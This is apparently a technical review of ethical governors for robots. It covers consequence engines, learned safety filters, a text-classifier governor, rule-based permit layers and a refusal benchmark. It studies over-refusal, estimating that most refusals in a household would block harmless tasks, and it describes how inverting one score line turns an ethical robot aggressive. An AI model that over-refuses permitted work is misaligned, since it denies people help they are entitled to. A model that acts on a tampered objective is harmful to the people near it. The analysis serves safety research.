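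The checker proved that whenever the robot believed that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, that person never fell in, but it could not prove that nobody ever fell in. A probabilistic analysis found that the first person was always safe, while the second fell in with a probability of about 72%. The robot's first move took it to the far corner, the nearest it could safely get to its goal. This often left the hole between it and the second person, so its later decisions could be correct but too late. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine evaluates one action at a time and can't detect when an action will lead to a state with only bad options, which is the kind of state a safe set is designed to exclude.

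They then tested the engine without any world at all. They gave it four actions and let the checker attach any combination of four predicted outcomes to each: the person in the hole, the robot in the hole, the person in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 65,536 cases. In all of them,

$$\text{selected}(a_1) \wedge \text{hole}(a_1) \;\rightarrow\; \text{hole}(a_2) \wedge \text{hole}(a_3) \wedge \text{hole}(a_4),$$

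where $\text{hole}(a)$ means that the engine predicts that the person will fall in if the robot does $a$. The engine therefore selects an action that it expects to harm the person in this way only if it expects the same of every other action.

The proof covers the engine's choice of action but not the simulator's predictions. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the person will stop at the edge, the engine can let her fall without violating the theorem. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, a later paper from the same group by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, argues that although nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, it is possible to show that the robot acts for the right reasons.

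Bremner and colleagues also dropped the single desirability score. They did so because arbitrary numbers can give a model checker infinitely many states to search, and a total makes it hard for people to see why one action beat another. Their robot compares actions rule by rule, in order of priority, and a recorder logs each decision for later inspection. They also added a planner that proposes new actions when every action the controller suggests would bring the person too close to danger. Such a planner could supply alternatives that a learned policy doesn't offer, but theirs relied on a rule of thumb written for this one task.

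### Turning the scores against the person

A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will harm them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated this with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two buttons on the floor replaced the cups. The robot knew which button was correct, but the stand-in for the human player did not. The robot could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either one, and it assumed that the player would follow its advice.

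The layer scored each action by how far from the wrong button the player and the robot would end up, using the same S-shaped curve as before. If $q_h$ is the resulting score for the player and $q_e$ the score for the robot, then the overall score $q$ was

$$q = \begin{cases} q_h & \text{for the ethical robot} \\ q_e & \text{for the competitive robot} \\ -q_h & \text{for the aggressive robot.} \end{cases}$$

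The three robots differed in this one line of code. The ethical robot pointed to the correct button when the player headed for the wrong one, and otherwise did nothing. The competitive robot went to the correct button itself and blocked the player's way. The aggressive robot lured players away from the correct button and did nothing if they were already heading for the wrong one.

Vanderelst and Winfield admit that this is hardly surprising. They worry about who might change that line. A manufacturer could do it for profit, a user or technician could choose bad settings, and a hacker could alter a whole fleet of driverless cars at once. In a preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had concluded that ethical robots needed regulation and legislation. By 2018 they had gone further, writing that even with strong governance, the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision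 making into safety-critical robots at all.

The argument applies most strongly to governors that can initiate actions. If a hacker inverts the test in a governor that can only block, the governor will stop harmless movements and let dangerous ones through. This may leave the robot useless, but the governor still can't generate a harmful movement itself. A consequence engine with an inverted score would search for harmful movements, and the planner that Bremner and colleagues added to help people would widen that search. Vanderelst and Winfield's claim that explicit ethics make a robot uniquely vulnerable is weaker for a robot with a VLA, though, because an attacker who can change its written instructions may not need to tamper with the governor's score.

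They also considered having the robot authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server. In the preprint, a failed check would disable the robot. In the 2018 version, the robot would keep operating without its ethical rules, so an attacker could remove them just by cutting the connection. Neither default is clearly safe for an arm supporting a person's weight.

### Predicting contact, slips and spills

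Winfield's simulator modelled robots moving around a flat floor. A consequence engine for an arm would have to predict whether a cup will slip in the gripper, how the coffee will move when the arm slows, and whether pulling one mug out of a cupboard will bring down the others. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) consider existing simulators inadequate for problems such as spilling liquids. They instead use a learned world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into an internal state $z$ and predicts how an action will change it.

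People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier $\ell$ learns to give failed states a negative value. A second network then learns, inside the world model's predictions, the value

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the state after action $a$. If $V$ is negative, the robot is heading for a failure whatever it does. This extends the prediction beyond a single action, which Dennis and colleagues' engine could not do. In each cycle, the governor predicts the state that the policy's next action would lead to, and if $V$ there is at or below a small positive threshold, it switches to a fallback that has learned to keep $V$ high.

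In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others, which it could touch and tilt but not knock over. Over 50 runs, the governor reduced the toppling rate from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. A rival method's results depended heavily on its risk limit. Lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced the toppling rate only from 28% to 22%, but the share of runs in which the arm neither toppled a block nor finished the task rose from 4% to 70%.

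Nakamura and colleagues then had a real robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations in which sweets spilled. They tested the governor on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. In 15 runs with the governor, spills were 63.6% less frequent than without it, but they still happened in about a quarter of runs and were mostly small. The governor did not interfere with a second policy that already lifted the bag safely.

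So learned models can predict some spills and toppling well enough to prevent many of them. Nakamura and colleagues caution that even a perfectly computed $V$ would offer assurance only relative to the data behind the world model and the classifier. One consequence is that a world model can predict a safe future for a situation its training data doesn't cover, and the governor then permits the action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) proposes a filter that addresses this by taking the model's uncertainty into account.

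A model can also fail because its sensors don't register the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) tested this with a robot arm that had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. The governor failed in 85% of trials with an ordinary camera, but succeeded in all 20 when an infrared camera was added. The lidded coffee cup posed the same problem, and the remedy there was also a sensor that responds to heat.

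Users can define failure while the robot is in use. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a governor that receives an image of the outcome to avoid and counts a predicted state as a failure if it is similar enough to that image, using a calibrated threshold. A household could show the robot a picture of a spilled drink, but it would be much harder to show in a picture that someone has not consented to being touched. The worry about tampering also returns, because whoever chooses the image decides what the robot will avoid.

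A bag of sweets doesn't react to a robot's intentions. To hand someone a cup of coffee, the arm would need to predict how the liquid will move, and it would still need a model of the human to predict whether the person will take hold of the cup, hesitate or pull away.

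## A robot-arm governor that scores task descriptions

Winfield's engine simulates the consequences of each action. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, March 2026) describes a governor for robot arms that instead evaluates a written description of the task. A text classifier estimates how likely the task is to be unethical. The governor converts this estimate into a risk score and sends the arm to a safe pose if the score is too high. The whole method fits into twelve lines of pseudocode, so readers can work out exactly what the score can represent.

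### From a sentence to a safe pose

The classifier is DistilBERT, a small language model often trained further to categorize text. Its training data come from the commonsense part of the ETHICS dataset, which contains first-person stories labeled for whether the narrator did something clearly wrong. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset. Crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote the short stories. The long ones came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and posts were included only if they had at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

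Given a task description, the classifier outputs a probability $p$ that the task is unsafe and a probability $1-p$ that it is acceptable. The governor then computes

$$R = 0.6\,p + 0.2\,\big(1 - \max(p,\,1-p)\big) + 0.2\,\mathrm{Var}(p,\,1-p).$$

If $R$ is below the threshold $\tau$, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to the safe pose. Unlike Arkin's governor, which refused by default, this one permits any task that scores low enough. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut say they chose the three weights empirically but give no value for $\tau$.

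### Three terms, one number

The three terms are supposed to capture the likelihood of harm, the model's uncertainty and the spread of its probabilities. With only two classes, however, $p$ determines all three. The uncertainty term is 0.2 times the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. The sample variance of two numbers is half the square of their difference, which here is $2(p-0.5)^2$. Substituting both gives

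$$R(p) = \begin{cases} 0.1 + 0.4p + 0.4p^2 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ 0.3 + 0.4p^2 & \text{if } p \ge 0.5. \end{cases}$$

Both pieces rise with $p$, and they meet at 0.40 when $p = 0.5$. The score therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.70 as $p$ increases, and any threshold on the score is equivalent to a threshold on $p$. With two classes, tasks with the same $p$ always have the same uncertainty, so the extra terms cannot affect a decision.

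Changes in the extra terms also nearly cancel, because the uncertainty term is largest when the classifier is undecided and the variance term is largest when it is certain. Together they add between 0.075 and 0.1 for any $p$, so the score is roughly $0.6p + 0.09$.

The published scores fit this formula. They run from about 0.12 to 0.67, which corresponds to values of $p$ from 0.05 to 0.96. (The other common definition of variance, which divides by two instead of one, would cap the score at 0.65.) The scores form two clusters, at 0.10–0.15 and 0.65–0.70, which correspond to values of $p$ below about 0.11 and above about 0.93. The clusters show only that the classifier is usually confident. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut take them as a sign that the governor separates routine tasks from dangerous ones, but an overconfident classifier would produce the same clusters.

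Rescaling $p$ in this way makes $\tau$ easy to misread.

| Threshold $\tau$ on the score | Governor overrides when |
|---|---|
| 0.10 or lower | always |
| 0.20 | $p \ge 0.21$ |
| 0.30 | $p \ge 0.37$ |
| 0.40 | $p \ge 0.50$ |
| 0.50 | $p \ge 0.71$ |
| 0.60 | $p \ge 0.87$ |
| above 0.70 | never |

If a designer set $\tau$ to 0.5 to stop every task that was more likely unsafe than safe, the governor would still let through tasks with a 70% chance of being unsafe.

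An uncertainty term could be useful if it came from another source, such as disagreement between several separately trained classifiers or a detector for unfamiliar text. Even then, it might not identify morally difficult cases. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty of three larger language models could distinguish clear-cut stories from about 1,000 that had divided Reddit voters. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, the models scored 58%, 69% and 56%.

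### Errors on everyday stories

The classifier labelled 73% of its validation items correctly, compared with the 54% it would have scored by labelling everything acceptable. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe items (33%) and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones as unsafe (22%).

The governor's classifier performs weakly on new data, and it errs more often on unsafe items than on safe ones. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut defend the weak performance by calling the governor a conservative safety filter, but a conservative filter would accept more false alarms to miss fewer unsafe items.

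They also present these figures as a measure of how well the governor recognises ethically critical robot actions, but the items were almost certainly stories from the ETHICS commonsense development set, not robot actions. The four counts add up to 2,782, exactly a fifth of the set's 13,910 stories, and a fifth of the data was held back for validation. The error rates therefore describe judgements about people's everyday behaviour, and the rates for a robot's tasks remain unknown.

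Even for stories, 73% is low. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues got 86.5% from BERT-base, an older and somewhat larger relative of DistilBERT, though on a different set of held-out stories. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested newer open models on ETHICS items such as "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat." Their method searches for the set of labels that is most coherent according to the model, without using human labels. It reached 86% with Llama-3.1-8B and 96% with Mistral-7B. So a designer could improve this governor considerably just by replacing the classifier.

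### When unsafe tasks are rare

About 46% of the validation stories were unsafe, but a household arm would presumably receive far fewer unsafe requests. If 1 task in 100 is unsafe and the error rates above carry over, then out of 10,000 tasks the governor would stop 67 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 2,140 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only about 3% of its overrides would be justified, and an arm given 50 tasks a day would refuse about 11 of them.

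Even if the classifier's miss and false-alarm rates both fell to 4%, only about a fifth of the overrides would be justified. At the present miss rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.7% for half of the overrides to be justified.

None of this can be seen from accuracy alone. In the same household, a governor that never intervened would be 99% accurate, while the one described here would be 78% accurate. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that accuracy is a poor measure of medical software because it counts both kinds of error as equally bad, and because comparing it across populations with different rates of disease is generally meaningless.

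### Setting the threshold from costs

A principled way to choose the threshold is to decide how bad each error is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard derivation. Let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the cost of a needless override and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of letting a harmful task through. Overriding has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and executing the task has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. The two are equal at

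$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}},$$

and the governor should override at or above that point. The threshold can be far below 0.5. Elkan's example is a bank that sensibly declines a large credit card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

If a harm is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, $p^*$ is 0.01, which corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.104. The range of scores that Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut give starts at about 0.12, so with this threshold their governor would send the arm to the safe pose for every task in that range.

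That result takes $p$ at face value as the chance that a household task is unsafe. But the classifier learned from stories of which almost half were unsafe, so its estimates are probably too high for a household where 1 task in 100 is. Elkan also proves how to correct for this. If the share of unsafe cases changes from $b$ to $b'$ and nothing else changes, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

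$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

Going from 46% to 1% divides the odds by about 85, so an estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.012. The corrected probability reaches 0.01 when the classifier outputs 0.46, and $\tau$ rises to about 0.37. The same judgement about how bad each kind of error is can therefore produce a governor that stops everything or one that behaves much like an ordinary classifier, depending on which population $p$ describes.

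The correction assumes that the classifier scores safe and unsafe robot tasks the same way it scores safe and unsafe stories. That is hard to believe, because the classifier learned from Reddit posts, which differ from task descriptions such as "move the pan to the back burner". Someone would need to test the classifier on labelled robot tasks before trusting either threshold.

If the published error rates hold for robots and 1 task in 100 is unsafe, the governor is worth using only when a harm is between about 32 and 240 times as bad as a needless stop. Below that range, it would be better to have no governor, and above it, to refuse every task.

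Elkan warns that people often write down costs that contradict each other because they measure them from different starting points. The simple formula invites this mistake, because it treats a justified override as free. If stopping the arm spills hot coffee, it does so whether or not the override was justified. Writing $C_{\text{stop}}$ for the cost of a justified override, the formula becomes

$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}} - C_{\text{stop}}}.$$

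If a harm has a penalty of 99 and any stop has a penalty of 40 because of the spill, the simple formula gives a threshold of 0.29 and the corrected one gives 0.40. If stopping is worse than the harm it prevents, the governor should never override, even when the harm is certain. The threshold therefore depends on how much harm the safe pose itself can cause.

A single $\tau$ also implies that a badly done task is equally bad, relative to a needless stop, whatever the task is. If passing a sponge badly is twice as bad as a needless stop, $p^*$ is 0.33. Passing a knife badly might be 999 times as bad, and $p^*$ would then be 0.001. A governor that reads the task description could look up a different threshold for each kind of object, which would be a better use of the text than the variance term.

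Letting the robot ask the user questions would also improve the governor. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the best rule for a heart-failure predictor that can refer cases to a human reviewer. The rule replaces the single threshold with two and refers the cases that fall between them. If asking the user is a fifth as bad as a needless stop, and a harm is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the arm should proceed when $p$ is below 0.002, refuse when $p$ is 0.8 or more, and ask the rest of the time.

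This rule assumes that the reviewer is never wrong. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) drop this assumption and add the cost of the reviewer's mistakes to the cost of asking. For a household robot, this added cost could be large because the person available to answer is often the one who gave the dangerous instruction.

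### Is $p$ really a probability?

All of these thresholds require $p$ to be calibrated, meaning that about 1 in 100 tasks with an estimate of 0.01 is unsafe. The usual check, described in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), is to group predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut do not report this check, and their training curves suggest that the classifier might fail it. The loss fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training stories but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on the validation stories. This loss is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so a model that always answered 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. By the end of training, the classifier's probabilities for new stories were much worse than a constant 0.5, although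 most of its labels may still have been right.

The combination is possible only if the classifier was nearly certain of many of its wrong answers. If its accuracy was still about 73% at that point, then when it was wrong, it gave the correct label a probability below 1% on (geometric) average. Some harmful tasks would therefore pass even a threshold of 0.01. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut acknowledge the overfitting but don't specify which stage of training produced the final classifier, and an early version might be reasonably calibrated.

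*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reports that an image classifier's calibration got worse late in training because the network could keep lowering its loss by pushing its probabilities towards 1. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), engineers often keep training classifiers after the test loss starts to rise because they care about the error rate rather than the loss. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) cites several studies that found BERT-style classifiers poorly calibrated and often overconfident.

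There are ways round the problem. An engineer can stop training when the validation loss is lowest, or rescale the probabilities afterwards. Elkan points out that a classifier with bad probabilities may still rank cases in the right order, in which case one can ignore the formula and find the best cut-off by experiment. (Conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from a held-out sample, also works without calibrated probabilities.)

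Flores and colleagues add that, for a single fixed decision, the probabilities need to be right only around the threshold. Even that takes a lot of data when the threshold is 0.01. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the permitted tasks are unsafe, a tester would have to examine about 300 of them and find none unsafe. Calibration isn't sufficient either. A governor that assigned 0.01 to every task in the example household would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish safe tasks from unsafe ones.

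### What the description leaves out

The governor's classifier receives only the text of the task description, so it scores "close the gripper" the same whether the gripper is empty or has someone's hand in it. The simulated tasks in the evaluation varied in how close people were and how dangerous the work was, but only through their descriptions. Someone giving an instruction in a kitchen would not normally mention that a toddler is standing by the hob. A vision model could write such descriptions automatically, but the governor would still miss anything the vision model overlooked.

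Wording can also change a score when the facts stay the same. Hendrycks and colleagues trained another language model to rate how pleasant situations were, and it gave "My cup is half full" a rating of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a rating of −1.7. A text-based governor may be similarly sensitive to phrasing, and the person making a request often chooses how to word it.

The score also stays the same while the arm moves, unless someone rewrites the description, so in practice the governor decides once, before the task begins. Its fallback is less demanding than that of a governor that has to stop a moving arm, although the arm may still be holding something from its previous task.

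Several of the paper's claims go beyond its method. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut call the governor neuro-symbolic and claim that it provides symbolic verification and formal compliance conditions. Their algorithm consists of a classifier, a weighted sum and a comparison with $\tau$, with no rules about obligations or prohibitions, and they prove nothing about its behaviour. They also claim that it is easier to interpret than purely data-driven filters. The formula is easy to read, but the governor outputs only a number from a neural network to explain why it stopped an action, whereas Arkin's governor could report which rule was responsible.

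The paper's introduction promises validation on a three-dimensional robot-arm platform. The results consist of training curves, the counts for the stories and the distribution of scores. The paper says that harmful tasks consistently triggered the safe pose and that safety improved without much loss of efficiency, but it gives no counts of harms, completed tasks or delays.

The best argument for the design is that it is meant to complement physical safety controls. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe it as an "intent-level" layer above those controls, and it was never meant to detect a hand in the gripper. Such a layer could be valuable because an arm can hand a child a bottle of pills slowly, gently and without touching anyone. A filter that monitors distance and force would not intervene, but a classifier that reads "give the child the pills" might. On this view, the right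 test is a collection of harmful and harmless robot instructions, and the lack of a camera matters only for requests such as "give her the pills", where the words don't specify who "she" is.

They acknowledge that text datasets may not capture perception, cultural differences or changing human behaviour, and that a fixed threshold simplifies ethical judgement. They plan to add vision, proximity sensing and physiological signals, and to test the governor on real robots.

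### Thresholds that adapt to the person

A fixed $\tau$ treats every user alike. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tried treating users differently in their Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, a simulation in which a robot decides which of a simulated person's commands to obey. The robot has a noisy estimate of each command's risk and measures of the person's trust, mood and character. It can comply, propose an alternative, or ask for clarification, which halves the noise in the risk estimate. It can also refuse plainly, with an explanation, with an empathetic explanation, or with an explanation and a safer suggestion.

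The refusal threshold changes with the person's state:

$$\tau_t = \tau_0 + c_{\text{trust}}\,(1 - \text{trust}_t) + c_{\text{val}}\,(1 - v_t),$$

where $v_t$ measures how positive the person's mood is, $\tau_0$ is 0.5 by default, and the result stays between 0 and 1. Kuzmenko and Shvai say that low trust or a bad mood raises $\tau_t$ and so makes the robot refuse more. This contradicts their own fixed-threshold policy, which refuses when the risk *exceeds* the threshold. Under that rule, a higher threshold means fewer refusals.

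For instance, if both coefficients are 0.2, the threshold is 0.5 for a happy, trusting person and 0.9 for someone with no trust and a mood of 0. If each asked for a task with a risk of 0.8, the robot would refuse the first person and obey the second. Replacing the plus signs with minus signs would give the intended behaviour.

Kuzmenko and Shvai compared simple rules with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, over 100 episodes each.

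| Policy | Risky commands that ended in harm | Refusals per episode | Share of refusals that were justified | Average trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 70.2% | 0 | – | 0.16 |
| Fixed threshold | 25.8% | 10.6 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Adaptive threshold | 25.9% | 10.7 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Learned policy | 0.5% | 19.2 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Adapting the threshold made almost no difference to safety. Trust was higher under the adaptive policy, but that policy also chose between empathic and constructive refusals, and the simulation's equations raise trust whenever the robot explains a refusal. The higher trust may therefore have nothing to do with the threshold.

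The learned policy was much safer, partly because it refused nearly twice as often. The policy's trust score is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark sets the ideal level at about 0.7 to discourage people from trusting a robot too much.

Kuzmenko and Shvai then compared four learned policies. With the kinds of people the policies had trained on, 1.3% to 1.9% of risky commands ended in harm. With unfamiliar people and noisier or otherwise altered conditions, 8.3% to 11.4% did, and average trust fell from above 0.9 to between 0.46 and 0.58. The safest policy in both tests used an action mask, which rules out compliance when the risk is high, much like a governor's block. The paper's abstract says that masking "eliminates unsafe compliance", but in these tests masking only reduced it.

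The ability to ask questions mattered more than information about the person's mood. In the familiar conditions, the full policy let 1.7% of risky commands end in harm. The figure rose to 3.1% without mood information, and to 5.0% when the policy could neither ask for clarification nor propose alternatives. This agrees with the cost calculation, in which asking a question carried a small penalty and was the best response over most of the range.

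The results favour keeping the threshold fixed and adapting how the robot refuses. A fixed threshold also has a moral justification when other people are at risk, since the user's mood does not change how dangerous boiling oil is to a child. The case for adapting the threshold is stronger when the only person at risk is the adult who gave the command, who may reasonably accept more danger than a stranger would.

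The evidence that people welcome refusals comes from a survey of 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine. They read short scenarios, such as a supervisor telling a robot to lift a crate that exceeds its rated capacity, and rated the robot's responses. On a scale of 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused with empathy and 6.20 when it refused and offered an alternative. But the request was clearly risky in all ten scenarios, so nobody rated a robot that refused a harmless one. In the household example above, harmless requests account for about 97% of the refusals.

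## Rule-based governors that check a robot's skills

A governor that uses written rules can give a reason for refusing a task and suggest an alternative, whereas a risk score computed from the task description provides neither. This works only if the robot's behaviour is divided into units that a rule can name, such as "grasp", "hand over" or "alert the nurse". Engineers call these units skills or capabilities. A planner, often a large language model, puts these skills in sequence, and a learned policy or an ordinary controller carries out each one. The governor can check a skill before it starts, monitor it while it runs, or both.

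### A rule and its exceptions

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built SLEEC@run.time, a governor for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). The robot helps patients with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet. A SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule consists of a default ("if this happens, do that") and a list of exceptions ("unless this is also true, in which case do something else"). The robot has nine such rules, including ones on sharing medical data and waking a patient for lunch.

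One of them applies during training sessions:

| Condition | Robot's response |
|---|---|
| The patient is not exercising | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| Unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected | Encourage the patient |
| Unless the robot has already encouraged the patient | Ask on its screen how the patient wants to go on |
| Unless the exercises have caused physical problems | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |

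If $C_0$ is the condition for the default, $C_1, C_2, \dots$ are the exceptions in order and $O_i$ is the response on line $i$, the robot carries out $O_i$ when

$$C_0 \wedge C_1 \wedge \dots \wedge C_i \wedge \neg C_{i+1}.$$

An exception therefore applies only if all the earlier conditions hold too. A patient who finishes every repetition and then gets chest pains will see the next exercise a minute later, because $C_1$ is false and the governor never checks the exception that calls the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would respond proportionately, and they argue that severe physical problems should be handled in the robot's main program, outside the SLEEC rules. That division is defensible, but a nurse who read the rule in plain English would probably assume that the robot always calls for help when a patient is in pain.

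Designers can also use the format to write down the exceptions that a robot under Arkin's constraint logic would need to catch a falling person. Others can then read and question those exceptions.

### From sensor readings to an obligation

SLEEC@run.time runs in a monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop. The monitor turns sensor readings into true-or-false conditions, such as whether the room is "too warm" (26°C or above). An enforcer handles analysis and planning by sending these conditions to a formal model of the rules, which determines the robot's obligations. An executor then translates each obligation into tasks and passes them to the robot's own behaviour manager, which drops whatever it had planned.

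The formal model is an abstract state machine, a kind of program that applies all its rules at once to the current state to compute the next one. Software tools can search such a model for rules that can never fire or that contradict each other. The designers can also add conditions that must always hold, such as that the robot never has to open and close a door at the same time. The same model that the tools check runs with the robot, and staff can upload a new version without rewriting the rest of the software.

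The last stage of the loop needs the most care with a robot arm. De Sanctis and colleagues require the robot to be in a stable state before its behaviour changes, so an arm pouring coffee would have to finish or stop safely before it could take up an obligation. The governor also depends on the behaviour manager to carry out each obligation. If that software fails to do so, SLEEC@run.time cannot enforce the obligation itself, because it has no separate connection to the motors.

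### What 750 correct decisions establish

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 random combinations of conditions and used the rules to work out what the robot should do in each. The governor's output matched the expected answer in all 750 cases. A test program supplied the conditions directly and stood in for the robot's perception and actuators, so the result confirms that the team translated the rules correctly into code. It can't show that the rules are good, because the expected answers came from the same rules.

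The published rule for starting a session seems to contain a mistake that such a test would miss. If a patient who values privacy is in a room that is too warm, the robot should ask for permission to keep the door open. But under the final exception, the robot does nothing if "permission was not asked". Read literally, this exception prevents the robot from ever asking, because it must do nothing until it has asked. This may be only a slip in the printed table, but a test whose expected answers come from the rule would pass with or without the mistake.

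Four researchers who had published on SLEEC, all working in fields related to computer science, reviewed the rules in interviews and suggested several changes. The patients and nurses whom the rules would affect did not take part.

The governor took an average of 76.1 milliseconds, and at most 104, to turn a change in conditions into an obligation. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds, and most of the rest was spent passing messages and running the surrounding software. An arm moving at half a metre per second would travel nearly 4 centimetres in 76 milliseconds, before it starts to brake. That delay matters if a hand enters the arm's path, but not for deciding whether to wake a patient.

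In tests with up to 1,200 clauses (defaults and exceptions), evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. The rehabilitation robot has only 23 clauses, so evaluation time is unlikely to be a problem soon.

The team also ran the training rule on a real humanoid robot, which chose the right response to the conditions. That prototype doesn't yet handle time limits, which are needed for the training rule's one-minute rest and for a mealtime rule that alerts a nurse if the robot cannot wake a patient within five minutes.

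### Giving each skill a permit

SLEEC rules start from the patient's situation and prescribe a response, whereas the "runtime governance layer" in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the skill that the robot is about to use. The layer sits between a planner and a UR5e robot arm on a mobile base, all in simulation. Each skill has a data sheet that lists its inputs, the conditions for starting it, the permissions it needs, its risk level and a way to undo it.

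Suppose the planner requests the skill "hand over" with a cup of coffee, a recipient and a speed. An admission check establishes whether the skill exists, whether the robot has permission to use it, and whether the current environment allows it. A policy check then examines the details of the request and has four possible outcomes:

- **Allow:** the skill starts as requested.
- **Modify:** the skill starts with safer settings, such as a lower speed.
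- **Deny:** the governor refuses the request.
- **Escalate:** a person decides.

While the skill runs, a watcher compares its force, speed, position and progress with the limits. If the watcher detects a violation, a recovery manager can pause the skill, retry it, undo it, start a different skill or hand control to a person. A log records every decision.

The rules depend on an environment profile. For instance, the profile for a simulation sets loose limits, while the one for a space shared with people sets stricter limits and requires human approval for riskier skills. A company could therefore move a robot from a warehouse to a kitchen by changing the profile, without retraining the robot's policy.

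In Qin and colleagues' example, a robot arm undoes a grasp by releasing the object and retracting. That works for a sponge on a table, but if the arm is holding hot coffee over someone's lap, letting go causes the harm that the governor should prevent. The right fallback depends on what the gripper is holding and where, so a single entry for each skill in the data sheets isn't enough.

The approach also needs a robot whose behaviour divides into skills. Qin and colleagues concede that a VLA that turns images directly into movements may give the governor nothing to admit or refuse. They suggest a hybrid in which a planner calls named skills and a learned policy carries out each one. The governor could then identify a skill such as handing over a cup, but the VLA would still determine the cup's path. Only the watcher could catch a bad path, and limits on contact energy would need a faster check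 closer to the motors.

### Checks before the robot moves

Qin and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials for each method and put an unauthorised request into half of them, such as a skill the robot had no permission to use or a movement into a forbidden zone. The governance layer intercepted 96.2% of these requests, compared with 59.5% for simpler rules that ignored context. It raised no false alarms at this stage. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the clear boundary between permitted and forbidden requests in their simulator, and expect false alarms on real robots.

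In a real office or kitchen, much of the difficulty is recognising that a rule applies. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) used a language model for this. The system, built at Google DeepMind, directed a fleet of mobile robot arms that collected training data in four office buildings over seven months. One model described the images from a robot's camera, and a language model proposed tasks. The language model's prompt contained a "robot constitution", a list of rules in plain language. Some were adapted from Asimov's laws. Others required the robots to avoid people, animals, sharp objects and electrical equipment, or stated that each robot had only one arm. The language model then checked its proposals against the constitution and rejected those that broke it.

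Ahn and colleagues examined 259 proposed tasks and judged that 31 were unsafe or impossible. The system's review rejected 17 of the 31 (55%) along with 28 acceptable tasks, so most of its 45 rejections were false alarms. Human operators caught the other 14 bad tasks, all of which the system had assigned to remote control by a person.

The constitution made a large difference in scenes the team had set up to be difficult, with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals in view. Without any rules, 18% of the proposed tasks were safe and feasible. This rose to 70% with the constitution in the prompt, and to 83% when the review used it as well. Ahn and colleagues stress that a language model may not follow its prompt, so they kept human supervisors and conventional robot safety controls.

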